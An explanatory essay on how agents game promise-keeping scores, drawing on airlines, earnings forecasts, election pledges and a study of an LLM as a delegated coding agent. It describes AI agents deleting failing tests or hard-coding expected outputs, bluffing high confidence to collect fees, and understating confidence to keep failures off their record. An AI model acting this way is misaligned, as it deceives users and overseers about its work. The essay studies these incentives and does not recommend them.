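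So a minute or two of padding is fairly clearly a response to the score. On the one route with both figures, most of the rest is an honest forecast of a slower journey, and the remaining few minutes could be caution, gaming or both.

In the on-time score, a flight that lands three hours late counts the same as one that lands 16 minutes late, so the on-time share can rise even as the longest delays become more common. Fortune (2025) describes an analysis of more than 30 years of flight data by Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics student at Harvard. He estimates that airlines pad their schedules by an average of 20 minutes, and finds that delays of three hours or more are four times as common as they were.

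The score also doesn't show why an airline's figure has changed. Southwest ranked first in January 2026 with 82.4% and last in June with 65.3%, and the published ranking would look the same whether its flights had become slower or its timetable tighter. Airlines already file the data needed to tell the two apart. Under the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number 40* (2025), the technical rules for 2026, they file each flight's scheduled and actual gate-to-gate times and the difference between them. The ranking uses only how late each flight arrived.

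DOT has been more active against promises that are too ambitious. Its *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections* (2009) made it an unfair practice to keep offering a chronically late flight. The text reproduced by CustomsMobile defines this as a domestic flight that is operated at least 10 times a month and is cancelled or arrives more than 30 minutes late over half the time. An airline breaks the rule if it offers such a flight for more than four months in a row. A schedule can break this rule by being too short but never by being too long, so the rule, like the ranking, encourages airlines to schedule more time for their flights.

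Airlines could once also improve their figures by attributing delays to mechanical faults. *Airlines Told to Publicize Records on Delayed Flights*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the original score left out delays caused by such faults, in the interest of air safety. GAO later found that DOT did not check whether the excluded flights had really had faults. The current rules include mechanically delayed flights.

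### Companies talk the target down

A listed company announces its profits every quarter, and investors check whether they meet analysts' latest forecast. These forecasts resemble a series of assigned promises because analysts write them, although managers can influence the analysts through what they disclose beforehand.

*The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) describes how analysts start the period with a forecast that is too high. They lower it as the announcement approaches, sometimes below the true figure, and the company's result then comes as a pleasant surprise. The paper cites a 1998 magazine estimate that forecasts for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, tended to start 5% to 8% above the eventual result.

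Investors appear to reward companies for beating the last forecast, regardless of how that forecast changed beforehand. They therefore treat the outcome much as a buyer treats the word "kept", without asking how demanding the promise was.

A manager gains most from a good surprise just before selling shares, and company rules often make that moment predictable. By 1997 about 80% of firms barred insiders from trading during blackout periods, typically in the two months before an announcement, so sales bunch just afterwards. Richardson and colleagues used this timing to test whether managers were behind the falling forecasts. With data from the mid-1980s to 2001, they compared companies whose insiders went on to sell more shares than they bought with companies whose insiders did not.

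For an average company, the last forecast before the announcement was too low in 66% of cases when insiders later sold shares and in 54% when they did not. Forecasts switched from too high early in the quarter to too low at the end in 27% and 21% of cases, respectively. These differences are noticeable but moderate.

Optimism that fades as news comes in would explain why forecasts fall, but not why they end up too low. In the 1980s forecasts tended to stay optimistic until the announcement, but in the mid to late 1990s the average forecast became pessimistic just before it. By then share options had become a large part of executives' pay, nearly half of it for chief executives by 1994, so more managers had a personal stake in the share price.

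Another explanation is harder to dismiss. A company may beat its forecast for innocent reasons, and insiders may then sell because the share price has risen. Richardson and colleagues could observe forecasts and share sales, but not managers' intentions or their conversations with analysts. They argue that the alternatives don't explain all of their results, which also include pessimistic forecasts before companies issue new shares. That makes guidance the likelier explanation but doesn't prove it.

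Analysts may go along with this to win business for their banks. Feng and McVay (2010) found that, before share offerings and other events that might bring their banks business, analysts gave managers' guidance more weight than its credibility and usefulness deserved. Their forecasts became less accurate, but their banks tended to win the underwriting work. Having a third party set the targets may therefore not stop easy promises, since the third party may have its own reasons to please the agent.

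Companies could instead manipulate the reported profit. Teoh, Chang and Zhang (2009) cite evidence that guiding the forecast is more common. Their study also considers managers who guide forecasts upwards so that the company deliberately misses them. It looks at this alongside share repurchases, and a company about to buy back its shares would want a lower share price. A score-maximiser would never arrange a miss, but these managers use the record for other purposes and sometimes benefit from making it worse.

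### Freelancers protect a score they can't work out

Freelancers on online platforms mostly face assigned promises. A client describes a job, and the freelancer decides whether to pursue it. Under the acceptance rule, a freelancer with a very high rating should avoid any client who might be hard to please.

Freelancers can apply the rule only if they know how the score works, and those on the platform studied in Rahman's *The Invisible Cage* (2021) didn't. A hidden algorithm evaluated them, and they couldn't predict its criteria or changes to those criteria. Rahman spent more than three years on interviews, archival data and observation as a registered user. He found that how freelancers reacted to the score depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had already fallen.

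*How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, a summary of the research, describes freelancers as extremely anxious that their score might drop for no apparent reason. The fear was worst among people who had seen it happen before, especially if they depended on the platform for their income.

The freelancer case is the weakest of the three tests of the prediction. Interviews can show that freelancers worry about their scores and change their behaviour as a result, but not how many worthwhile jobs they refuse because of that worry. A freelancer who turns down a difficult client may be protecting a rating or may just want to avoid the difficulty, and an observer can't tell which.

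Freelancers' dependence on the platform for income is informative, though, because a score-maximiser's fear of a bad rating would not vary with its bank balance. Rahman's freelancers care about the score because it controls their access to clients, and those with most to lose from a bad rating are also least able to be choosy about work. Someone with rent due may have to take a risky job that a freelancer with other income could refuse to protect their rating.

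Keeping the formula secret makes precise gaming harder, but it also prevents freelancers from responding to the score as the platform presumably wants, by getting better at what it measures. Rahman (2024), in *Inside the Invisible Cage*, adds that those who run such algorithms can change the rules without notice or explanation and leave workers with no recourse.

### A kept promise is good enough

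Padding and guidance would be less attractive if people admired ambitious promises, or were especially grateful to someone who promised little and delivered a lot. Experiments by Ayelet Gneezy of the University of California, San Diego, and Nicholas Epley of the University of Chicago suggest that people feel little of this extra gratitude.

Gneezy told PsyPost that her interest began when she noticed that Amazon's deliveries to her always arrived earlier than promised, and that she didn't appreciate it.

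Chicago Booth describes an experiment in which 60 students could earn money for each puzzle solved, up to 40 puzzles. The students didn't have time to solve them all alone, so each had a helper who promised to solve 10. On the researchers' instructions, some helpers solved only 5, others 10 and others 15. Gneezy told Time that people give no more credit for exceeding a promise than for keeping it, even when they benefit from the extra effort.

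Other experiments used imagined and remembered promises. In one, people pictured a friend who had promised feedback on a paper, and, as Epley explained to Government Executive (2014), they were no more positive about a friend who did more than promised. Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* charts how happy people felt on a scale from −5 to 5:

| Promise | At the time | Looking back |
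|---|---|---|
| Broken | −3 | −2 |
| Kept | 4 | 3 |
| Exceeded | 3 | 3.5 |

Given these ratings, a helper has a strong reason to promise low. Suppose a helper is equally likely to solve 10 or 15 puzzles, and that the ratings people gave at the time are a guide to how others will respond. A helper who promises 15 breaks the promise half the time and gets an average rating of 0.5, while one who promises 10 always keeps or exceeds it and averages 3.5. The student receives the same number of puzzles on average either way.

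The calculation leaves out how the student feels on hearing "10" instead of "15". The puzzle experiment doesn't measure this either, because every helper made the same promise. The students also couldn't choose another helper, and in Lindstädt and Staton's model, that is when everyone claims to be worse than they are. With a free choice, the student might well have picked the helper who offered 15.

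Their model also gives senders a bonus for exceeding a low claim, which seems to conflict with these results. Gneezy's distinction between expectations and promises may resolve this. She finds that people are happier when someone exceeds their expectations, but argues that a promise is more than an expectation because people treat it as a social contract. Investors can reward a company for beating an analyst's forecast by a wide margin because the forecast is an expectation, whereas a helper who makes a promise only has to keep it. A final experiment is consistent with this: people seem to overvalue kept promises rather than undervalue exceeded ones, according to the abstract that CME Outfitters reproduces.

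An agent that makes a low promise may therefore get little thanks for exceeding it, but the low promise protects the agent from the large penalty for falling short. Because exceeding a promise earns so little thanks, the agent also has much less reason to do it.

### Where an artificial agent would differ

An airline that cared only about its punctuality record could make it nearly perfect by scheduling more time for each flight. On the invented route, allowing 220 minutes for the 120-minute flight would make it on time 99.7% of the time. Real airlines also set their own schedules, but only 76.8% of their flights were on time in the first eleven months of 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. InvestigateTV's *Flight delays and tarmac waits hit worst levels in years, report finds* (2026) reports a consumer group's finding that 2025 was the worst year for punctuality since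 2014.

Airlines accept this because longer scheduled times raise crew costs and may lose customers to faster flights. GAO noted in 1988 that airlines have a reason to keep scheduled connections short, because passengers prefer a shorter total journey. Likewise, a freelancer who refuses every doubtful job gives up the income from those jobs. In each case, an incentive outside the score limits how far the agent will go to protect it.

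A program trained with the score as its only reward has no crews or rent to pay, so the human evidence should predict the direction of the effect in such a program but not its size. Airlines added two minutes to their timetables under a constraint the program doesn't have, since they must pay for every extra minute.

Customers' money can also lead an agent to make promises that hurt its record, as DOT suspected of Delta and Eastern at Atlanta. An artificial agent that sometimes makes a risky promise for a high fee is behaving like those airlines. One that refuses such promises at any price, and keeps making promises it is almost certain to fulfil, is probably trying to maximise its score.

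## Deciding what counts as a promise and as keeping it

The airline score is unusually easy to assess because the 15-minute cutoff settles every case. Most promises have no such rule, so somebody has to decide which statements count as promises and whether the agent kept them. Each decision can give a score-maximiser a way to raise its score without performing better.

### Wording that nothing can contradict

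In *A static theory of promises*, Bergstra and Burgess call a promise broken only when, from any reasonable point of view, the agent has not kept it and certainly never will. This definition favours the agent. "We will provide a good service" is hardly ever broken, because some reasonable person could call almost any service good. "We will deliver 60 units", with no date given, isn't broken as long as the units may still arrive. An assessor who counts every promise that isn't broken as kept will record both promises as kept.

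Researchers who study election pledges avoid this problem by leaving out vague statements. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) compared what parties in 12 countries promised with what happened after the election. They counted a statement as a pledge only if it committed the party to one specific action or outcome that a researcher could test. The firmness of the language didn't matter, so "We support" could introduce a pledge, but they classed a promise to make sure the government "shows respect for families" as rhetoric.

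Applying this rule takes judgement. Nine researchers independently marked the pledges in part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto. Between them they found 99, but the average pair agreed on only 74% of these. They agreed more about fulfilment. When seven researchers sorted 40 pledges into fully, partly and not fulfilled, pairs gave the same answer 93% of the time. (That task was easier in one respect, because a specialist on each country had already collected the evidence for everyone.)

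Parties that went on to govern fulfilled 59% of their pledges at least partly (5,044 of 8,547). British governments, all single-party majorities, did so for 86% of theirs. These figures come from a manuscript version covering 54 election campaigns, while the published article by Thomson and colleagues covers 57.

The 59% depends on several decisions about what to count:

- Partial fulfilment is enough. A party that promises to cut a tax from 20% to 15% and cuts it to 17.5% has partly fulfilled its pledge.
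- Promises to leave things as they are count too. There were 755 of them, and parties at least partly fulfilled 89%. Without them, the overall rate falls to 56%.
- The party need not have brought about the result. In Germany, 45% of the opposition parties' pledges came at least partly true although those parties held no office. Some of these pledges may have matched the government's own, or concerned policies that any government would have adopted.

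Bergstra and Burgess likewise find it plausible to ask for some causal link between the agent's behaviour and the outcome, but don't insist on one. An assessor who follows them will give an agent credit for promising what other people were going to do anyway.

Leaving vague statements out of the count also creates a loophole. A party that is sure of achieving five aims and doubtful about five others can state the first five precisely and the rest vaguely. Its kept share will then be 5 out of 5, although voters heard ten promises. Thomson and colleagues are sceptical that experienced parties tailor their pledges to the chance of success. They point out that Republican platforms in the United States regularly promise a constitutional amendment banning abortion, which would need unrealistically large majorities. Like the airlines at Atlanta but unlike a score-maximiser, parties have other things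 to gain from a risky promise, such as the loyalty of key supporters.

The alternative is to keep vague promises on the list and label them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, does this in its *Government Tracker*, which had covered 95 government pledges by July 2026. Its staff began by searching Labour's 2024 manifesto for measurable pledges and found nearly 300. Even so, Full Fact's *Broken promises?* reports that 12 of the 51 pledges covered by March 2025 were difficult or impossible to rate meaningfully, and that nine more lacked important information about how to measure success. Only three of the 51 were labelled "unclear or disputed" that month, according to Full Fact's *Our Government Tracker’s four months old*, so counting the labels would have missed most of the pledges with these problems.

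### Conditions and excuses

Agent A from the earlier example delivers 60 units 40% of the time. Suppose it promises 60 units "unless our suppliers let us down", and the assessor removes excused failures from the record. If the agent blames its suppliers for half of its failures, its kept share rises from 40% to 40/70, or about 57%. If it blames them for every failure, its kept share is 100%.

An excuse that always works also reverses the earlier acceptance rule, under which the agent turned down risky work. A success now raises the agent's score and a failure doesn't count against it, so the agent should accept every task it has any chance of completing. The promisee then sees a perfect record from an agent that agrees to everything.

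Banning all conditions would penalise an agent whose factory floods, and would push agents to promise less. It makes more sense for the assessor to accept only conditions that someone other than the agent can check.

The experiment in *Promises, image concerns, and excuses* (Grubiak, 2025) shows how important checking is. Paired students could promise each other to choose £6 each over £10 for themselves and nothing for their partner. Students had to finish a counting task before they could choose. If they ran out of time, a computer picked one of the two options at random.

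In one version of the experiment, students had five minutes for a task that took less than two, so a selfish result was almost certainly deliberate. In the other, the computer could cut them off at any moment, so a partner who received nothing couldn't tell whether the student or the computer was responsible. Among students who had exchanged promises and finished the task, 24.2% broke their promise in the first version and 51.1% in the second. Students learned which version they were in only after promising, so the chance to blame the computer can't have affected what they promised.

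The groups were small, with 33 and 45 students. Nearly half of the second group kept their word even though they could have broken it without being found out. Grubiak also checked whether students worked slowly in the hope that the computer would make the selfish choice for them, and found no sign that they did.

An agent may be excused for breaking a promise even if it wrote no escape clause. Mittlaender Leme de Souza (2024), in *Incomplete Promises and the Norm of Keeping Promises*, finds that people consider it more acceptable to break a promise that didn't address the circumstances that arose. Even neutral people thought so, and an assessor is supposed to be neutral. A short promise that mentions no difficulties may therefore be judged more leniently than one that addresses them.

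### The letter and the purpose

Suppose an online shop's program charges the wrong delivery fee on some orders. A software agent offers to fix it and promises that "tests will pass". The tests run ten sample orders through the program and compare the fees with the expected ones. Two of the ten currently fail.

| What the agent does | Do the tests pass? | Are the fees right? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the two failing tests | Yes, the eight that remain | No |
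| Makes the program recognise the ten sample orders and return the expected fees | Yes | No |
| Corrects the calculation | Yes | Yes |
| Corrects the calculation, but one test expects a wrong fee | No | Yes |

An assessor who looks only at the test results will record "kept" for the first three and "broken" for the fourth. A score-maximiser will prefer one of the first two even if a proper repair takes no more effort, because a repair might fail and the shortcuts almost certainly won't. Judging by the purpose gives the right verdict in all four cases, but the assessor then has to know what the shop's owner wanted and try some orders that aren't in the tests.

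The purpose of a promise is harder to establish when it was made to millions of people. Labour's manifesto ruled out higher "rates" of income tax. The government has left the rates alone but extended a freeze on the thresholds at which people start to pay them, so working people will pay more tax than they otherwise would. Labour says the pledge applies only to the headline rates, but the chancellor had earlier appeared to say that extending the freeze could breach the manifesto.

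Full Fact's *Government Tracker FAQs* gives a sensible general rule for such cases, which is to ask what a reasonable, fair-minded voter would have understood. If most voters would have understood a pledge in one clear way, Full Fact holds the government to it, whatever explanation the government offers later. The rule didn't settle whether the tax pledge was broken, and Full Fact's *Our Government Tracker’s verdict on whether Labour has broken its manifesto commitments* rates the pledge as "unclear or disputed" for now.

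### Influence over the assessor

The more an assessor relies on judgement, the more an agent gains by influencing that judgement. Suppose that out of 100 promises an agent has clearly kept 80 and clearly broken 10, and that people could reasonably disagree about the other 10. Its kept share will be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.90, depending on the assessor. The agent can try to get the disputed promises counted as kept, and it can word its promises so that more of them end in dispute. Bergstra and Burgess note that when the promiser thinks a promise was kept and the promisee doesn't, the promiser may have intended that disagreement.

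An agent can influence the verdict on whether it kept a promise by supplying the evidence or helping to choose the assessor. It can also influence an assessor who might want its business, as companies did with the analysts who forecast their profits. In the extreme case, the agent controls the counterparty that reports the outcome.

As a safeguard, the assessor can itself promise to follow certain criteria, an idea Bergstra and Burgess mention in passing. Full Fact does something close to this. Its fact-checkers discuss each rating with at least two senior colleagues, publish their reasons and sources, and invite readers to object. To get a favourable rating, an agent then has to persuade several people in public. The invitation to object probably helps the agent somewhat, since a government has more reason to contest a "not kept" rating than anyone else has to contest an "achieved" one.

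### Promising late

In the promise game the agent speaks before it acts, but the rules don't specify how long before. *A static theory of promises* includes an example of a promise that the speaker fed the cat while its owner was away, so a promise can even be about something already done.

If agent A may count its stock before promising, it can promise 73 units when it has 73 in the warehouse, so it will keep every promise without promising less than it can deliver. This works well for a buyer who buys that day. But a buyer who has to order a month ahead can't tell from the record how well the agent predicts its own output, because the agent has never had to predict it.

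### Withdrawing a promise

If the assessor deletes withdrawn promises, an agent that finds out early that it will fail can protect its score by withdrawing. Suppose agent A promises 60 units every round, learns a day ahead how many it will have, and withdraws whenever the number is below 60. It withdraws 60% of its promises and has a kept share of 1.0.

Agents don't always announce that they are withdrawing a promise. According to Bergstra and Burgess, a later promise withdraws an earlier one if the agent can't keep both. They therefore say an observer has to do "promise withdrawal monitoring", which means checking whether each new promise conflicts with an old one badly enough to withdraw it. For example, a seller that promises 60 units to one buyer and then promises its entire output to another has withdrawn the first promise, whether or not it tells the first buyer.

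This monitoring requires checking all of an agent's promises together, because comparing them two at a time can miss conflicts. Suppose agent A, which can produce at most 100 units, promises 40 to each of three buyers for the same day. It could keep any two promises but not all three. An assessor can spot this only by knowing A's capacity and seeing all of its promises, and each buyer probably sees only one.

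### Renegotiation

An agent may revise a promise without trying to evade it. A supplier that rings ahead to say an order will be short is more useful than one that says nothing, and the customer may be happy to agree new terms.

Krupka, Leider and Jiang (2021), in *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*, ran an experiment with 282 participants to study how renegotiation affects behaviour. Participants played in pairs, here called the promiser and the partner. The partner chose whether to trust the promiser or to end the game with $2 each. At the same time, the promiser chose whether to promise to roll a die, which would give the partner a good chance of winning $10. Promising had no strategic value because the partner couldn't hear the promise before choosing, but 82% of promisers still made it.

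The promiser then learned whether rolling would cost nothing, $3 or $6 out of a possible $10. The partner found out how much money resulted, but not whether the promiser had rolled.

For 188 of the participants there was a surprise. If rolling was costly, the promiser could ask the partner to bear about half of the cost. With a cost of $6, the terms were:

| Promiser's action | Promiser earns | Partner's chance of $10 |
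|---|---|---|
| Doesn't roll | $10 | none |
| Rolls on the original terms | $4 | 5 in 6 |
| Rolls on the revised terms | $7 | 1 in 2 |

If the partner refused, the promiser was no worse off financially than before. Agreeing cut the average value of a roll to the partner from $8.33 to $5, so agreeing paid only if it made a roll at least two-thirds more likely.

Where renegotiation wasn't possible, promisers rolled 92% of the time when it cost nothing and 32% when it cost $6. At the $6 cost, 43% of those who had promised rolled, and none of those who hadn't. (Someone allowed to wait until the cost was known could have promised only when rolling was free, and would have looked far more reliable.)

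To estimate the effect of renegotiation, Krupka and colleagues matched people who could renegotiate with people who couldn't. Matched people had made the same choice about promising, faced the same cost and held similar views about what was appropriate. Those who asked for new terms rolled 34 percentage points more often than their matches, though this estimate is only weakly significant (p = 0.075). When the cost was $6, they rolled 60 points more often (p = 0.030).

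Krupka and colleagues conclude that successful renegotiation increases trustworthiness. The two estimates don't quite establish this, because they include the roughly half of people whose partners refused. A second task supports it better. Participants rated how socially appropriate it was to roll or not to roll, on a scale from −1 to 1. For someone who had promised and faced the $6 cost, the average gap between the two ratings was 1.07 without renegotiation, 1.37 after the partner agreed to new terms, and 0.46 after the partner refused. People seem to think that a partner who shares the burden deserves more loyalty.

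Many promisers never asked for new terms (45% when the cost was $6 and 68% when it was $3). Those who thought rolling was strongly appropriate in every situation, even after a refusal, were about 40 percentage points less likely to ask than everyone else. An assessor would therefore learn little from counting an agent's requests for new terms, because the people who don't ask include some of the most conscientious as well as some who break their promises.

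The experiment shows that renegotiation can help people keep their word when they haven't planned to renegotiate. An agent in a repeated game would know that it could renegotiate, so it could promise 60 units to win an order while expecting to settle for 40. A buyer with an event the next day may accept 40 because there is no time to find another seller. If the assessor compares the delivery with the revised terms, the promise will be recorded as kept.

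### A pledge changed in public

A promise can be renegotiated only if there is a promisee who can accept or refuse the change, and a promise to the public has no such promisee. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that if the company lacked a significant lead over a competitor, it would no longer pause.

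The reason in Semafor's headline is practical. If a company without a lead pauses, its rivals carry on, and they may be no more careful. The argument against the change is that a pledge to pause matters most when competitors are close, and the new condition releases the company from its pledge in that situation.

An assessor can calculate a kept-share score without settling that argument, but must decide how to record the old pledge. Suppose the company dropped the pledge before anything had triggered the pause. Deleting the pledge from the record would let any agent escape a promise by withdrawing it in time. Full Fact would record it as "not kept" and track the new version separately, as it does even when a government had good reasons to change course, such as a war or a pandemic. But then an agent that announces a change early gets the same mark as one that breaks its promise without warning,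 so a score-maximiser has no reason to give notice.

A third verdict, "withdrawn", would be more accurate. A withdrawn promise should still count among the promises made, or agents could again escape a promise without lowering their kept share. An agent that had kept 7 out of 8 promises and then withdrew a ninth would have a kept share of 7/9, or 0.78, the same as if it had broken the ninth. But readers could see from the label, the date and the stated reason that the agent had withdrawn the promise openly and before any test, and judge how much weight to give its next one.

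## Judging an agent's own statement of confidence

An agent can hedge a promise. "I will probably deliver the 60 units" is still a promise because it sets an expectation, but one failure doesn't break it. An agent is calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 85% of the tasks to which it gives an 85% chance, and only a long run of such statements can show this. Scoring rules that reward accurate forecasts rely on such a run, but a promisee often has to decide after hearing a single statement.

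In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an agent that knows its exact chance of success and can profit by misstating it. Calibration in the usual sense doesn't help here, because the agent's private estimate is already correct.

### The user's choice

In the opening example, a software engineer works with an AI coding agent. For each task, the agent reports high or low confidence, and the engineer then decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. Doing it herself always works but takes more effort than delegating, which may fail.

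In the numbers that Arghal and colleagues use for their experiment, a finished task is worth 1 to the user, her own effort costs 0.50 and the agent's fee is 0.10. The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. Her average payoffs are therefore:

| Task | Does it herself | Delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Hard | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The person delegating wants to hand over the easy tasks and keep the hard ones, but only the agent knows which are which. Delegating a task is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 60%.

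Agents differ in ability and in honesty. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever will earn it the most in fees, which it collects even if it fails. The user starts with some belief about the agent's ability and some belief about its honesty, and revises both as she goes. If she doesn't delegate a task, she doesn't learn whether the agent would have succeeded.

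The theory covers two rounds. Arghal and colleagues use the second to represent all the agent's later business, and let the agent weight the two rounds differently.

### The trust index

Suppose that every strategic agent always reports high confidence. A high report then comes either from an easy task or from a strategic agent bluffing about a hard one. The trust index is the ratio of the two probabilities:

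trust index = P(task is easy) / P(task is hard and agent is strategic)

If honesty and ability are unrelated, as they are at the start of the game, this equals

[*θ* / (1 − *θ*)] / (1 − *h*)

where *θ* is the chance that the task is easy, given what the user believes about the agent's ability, and *h* is the chance that the agent is honest. With the payoffs above, she should delegate after a high report if the index is at least 1.8.

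Suppose she thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or not. Half of all tasks are then easy and a quarter are hard tasks given to a strategic agent, so the index is 2. She delegates after a high report, and the agent succeeds 62% of the time, barely above her break-even point. If she thought only 30% of agents were honest, the index would fall to 1.43. She would then do everything herself, including tasks that an honest agent had correctly described as easy.

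### Why honest reporting breaks down

Suppose the user believes that every report is honest. After a report of high confidence, she is certain that the task is easy. If the agent then fails, she assumes the task was one of the 15% of easy tasks that go wrong, and she thinks no worse of the agent's honesty. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence, take the fee and fail without damaging its reputation.

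The bluff also improves the agent's reputation. Her estimate of the chance that the agent is able rises from 50% to 80% after a high report and falls to 20% after a low one, because able agents get more easy tasks. The agent gains now and later by lying, so honest reporting by everyone can't be an equilibrium. In the final round, the agent has no later business to protect, so only the immediate gain from lying matters.

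(The proof for the first round sets aside final-round equilibria that both parties would gladly swap for another. If these are allowed, truthful reporting can survive, but only where the agent expects to earn the same whichever report it makes.)

A more suspicious user expects every strategic agent to report high confidence on everything. Starting again from even odds, her beliefs change as follows:

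| What she observes | Chance it is honest | Chance it is able | Delegates after the next high report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| High report, then success | 46% | 75% | Yes |
| High report, then failure | 13% | 36% | No |
| Low report, so she does the task herself | 100% | 20% | Yes |

A success makes the agent look more able but slightly less honest, because strategic agents send more high reports. A single "reputation" score would not show these opposite changes.

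### When the agent bluffs

Given these beliefs, a strategic agent facing a hard task can bluff and collect today's fee, but 85% of the time it will fail and lose the next one. It should bluff on every hard task if it values today's fee at more than 0.85 times the next one.

A more patient agent bluffs on some hard tasks and not others. It can't bluff every time, but if it stopped, the user would again have reason to treat a failure as bad luck, and bluffing would again carry no penalty. For even odds on honesty and ability, the paper's formulas give a bluffing rate of about 65%. Further patience leaves this rate unchanged and affects only how often the user, who is undecided at that point, gives the agent another chance.

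Patience doesn't restrain an agent with an excellent reputation at all. If the user thinks it 90% likely to be honest and 90% likely to be able, she will delegate to it again even after a failure, so a strategic agent in this position bluffs on every hard task. Her risk is still modest, because few agents with that reputation are strategic. (There is also a narrow range of beliefs in which even a success after a high report loses her trust. There the agent bluffs every time only if it cares more about today's fee than the next one.)

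### Being refused leaves no failure on the record

An agent that reports low confidence on a hard task gives up the fee, but the user then does the task herself, so nobody sees the agent fail. In the Confidence Game, this report is truthful and serves the user well. It also keeps the agent's most likely failures off its record, just as making easy promises does.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a tactic in which an agent accepts only simple tasks. An agent that understates its chances of success gets the same benefit less visibly, because it leaves the refusal to the user. An assessor who counts how often the agent turns work away would record no refusals.

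A strategic agent in this model has little reason to go further and report low confidence on an easy task, since it would forfeit a fee for work it would probably do well. Arghal and colleagues show that it does so only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents make that reading harder to justify, because they report every easy task as easy. If 20% of agents are honest, the strategic ones would have to report high confidence on hard tasks at least 25 percentage points more often than on easy ones to offset the honest reports. If half or more are honest, no equilibrium of this kind exists.

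The conclusion changes for a score-maximiser because it has no fee to forfeit. Suppose a high report counts as a promise, and the assessor scores only the tasks that users delegate. An agent that has kept 90 of 100 promises has a smoothed score of 0.89. Its next task is easy, with an 85% chance of success, but accepting it would lower the agent's score on average. Under the acceptance rule, the agent therefore reports low confidence and the user does the work herself. She loses the 0.25 she would have gained by delegating, and this loss doesn't appear in the agent's record.

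Arghal and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2015 working paper by Fanny Camara and Nicolas Dupuis, in which an expert cares only about reputation. A client who follows advice to do nothing learns less about how good the expert is, so the expert leans towards advising inaction. A better initial reputation can make such an expert less credible.

### A language model in the agent's place

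To test a real system, Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI. The prompt stated the true chance of success, either 85% or 15%, so a false report couldn't result from misjudging the task. The user was a mathematical rule, and the experiment recorded only the model's first-round report.

The experiment covered all 100 combinations of five levels of the user's belief in the agent's honesty, five levels of her belief in its ability and four weights on the first round's fee. Each combination included easy and hard tasks, presented 20 times each, which produced 3,999 usable answers in total.

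The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It also did so on 98.3% of the easy ones, so it almost never understated its chances. The theory makes predictions for the 16 pairs of beliefs at which the user would act on a high report:

| Would the agent's reputation survive a failure? | Weight on the first fee | Model bluffs on hard tasks | Theory predicts |
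|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Lower | 59% | 100% |
| Yes | Higher | 75% | 100% |
| No | Lower | 56% | 57% |
| No | Higher | 69% | 100% |

The close match in the third row is less impressive than it looks because the predicted rates behind that average range from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rate hardly varied. The model bluffed more when the first fee had more weight, but it did so even where that weight should make no difference according to the theory.

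The prompt also required the model to state what it expected to earn from each report. The model estimated a chance of about 68% that the user would accept a high report when she was certain to accept it. When the next fee was guaranteed, the model expected to earn less than half of that fee. When its own estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model bluffed less than the theory predicts because it misjudged the user. If they are right, a model that predicted the user's behaviour more accurately would bluff more.

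The prompt did much to encourage bluffing by telling the model that it was a strategic agent, that such an agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its earnings. The experiment therefore shows what this model does when given that goal, but provides little evidence about whether it would adopt the goal unasked. Bluffing also varied with the wording, from 56% to 86% across the five versions of the prompt for which Arghal and colleagues report rates. The headline figure comes from the version with the least bluffing.

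### The same model on real questions

In a second test, the model had to judge its own chances. Arghal and colleagues gave it multiple-choice mathematics questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark, once plainly and once as the first round of the game, and let it state any confidence from 0 to 1. They compared 1,088 pairs of answers, covering 478 questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
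| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Extra confidence when right, compared with when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Correct when stated confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model's overconfidence doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. Nearly two-thirds of the increase came from less accurate answers and about a third from higher stated confidence. Arghal and colleagues couldn't establish why the answers got worse. Accuracy still fell when they shortened the prompt, allowed longer answers or dropped the instruction to reason.

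The third row is better evidence that stated confidence became less useful, because users deciding whether to rely on an answer need confidence to be higher when the answer is right. In the game, 56% of the stated confidences were exactly 1, so a user who received one of those could not tell a sure answer from a doubtful one.

### What the bluffing costs the user

Arghal and colleagues measure the gains from delegation as the difference between the user's payoff with a perfectly honest agent and her payoff with no agent. They calculate that a user who takes every report at face value would lose 68% of these gains if strategic agents reported as the language model did in the main experiment.

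The loss is large because a bluff hurts her more than an honest high report helps her. Delegating a hard task leaves her 0.45 worse off than doing it herself, while delegating an easy one leaves her only 0.25 better off. The 68% figure depends on the fee and the chances of success.

Knowing exactly how often strategic agents bluff would recover only 29% of the user's loss. The other 71% comes from lost information, because a high report could now mean either an easy task or a bluff, and she has to accept or refuse both together. Even a user who understands the game perfectly therefore loses nearly half of the gains from delegation. She can't lose more than all of them, as long as her beliefs about the mix of agents are right, because she can always stop delegating.

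A trusting user has no such protection. If every agent is strategic and none is able, she loses 562% of the potential gains and would be far better off without an agent. Her loss shrinks as the share of able agents rises, and at 64% she does as well as she would without an agent. Even when all agents are able, she still loses 36% of the potential gains.

For these figures, Arghal and colleagues measured only first-round reports and assumed that strategic agents always report high confidence in the second round. They also assumed that less able agents report the way the able agent does. When they checked this on 20 combinations, a model that was told it was less able bluffed 11 percentage points less often, so the published losses are probably somewhat too high.

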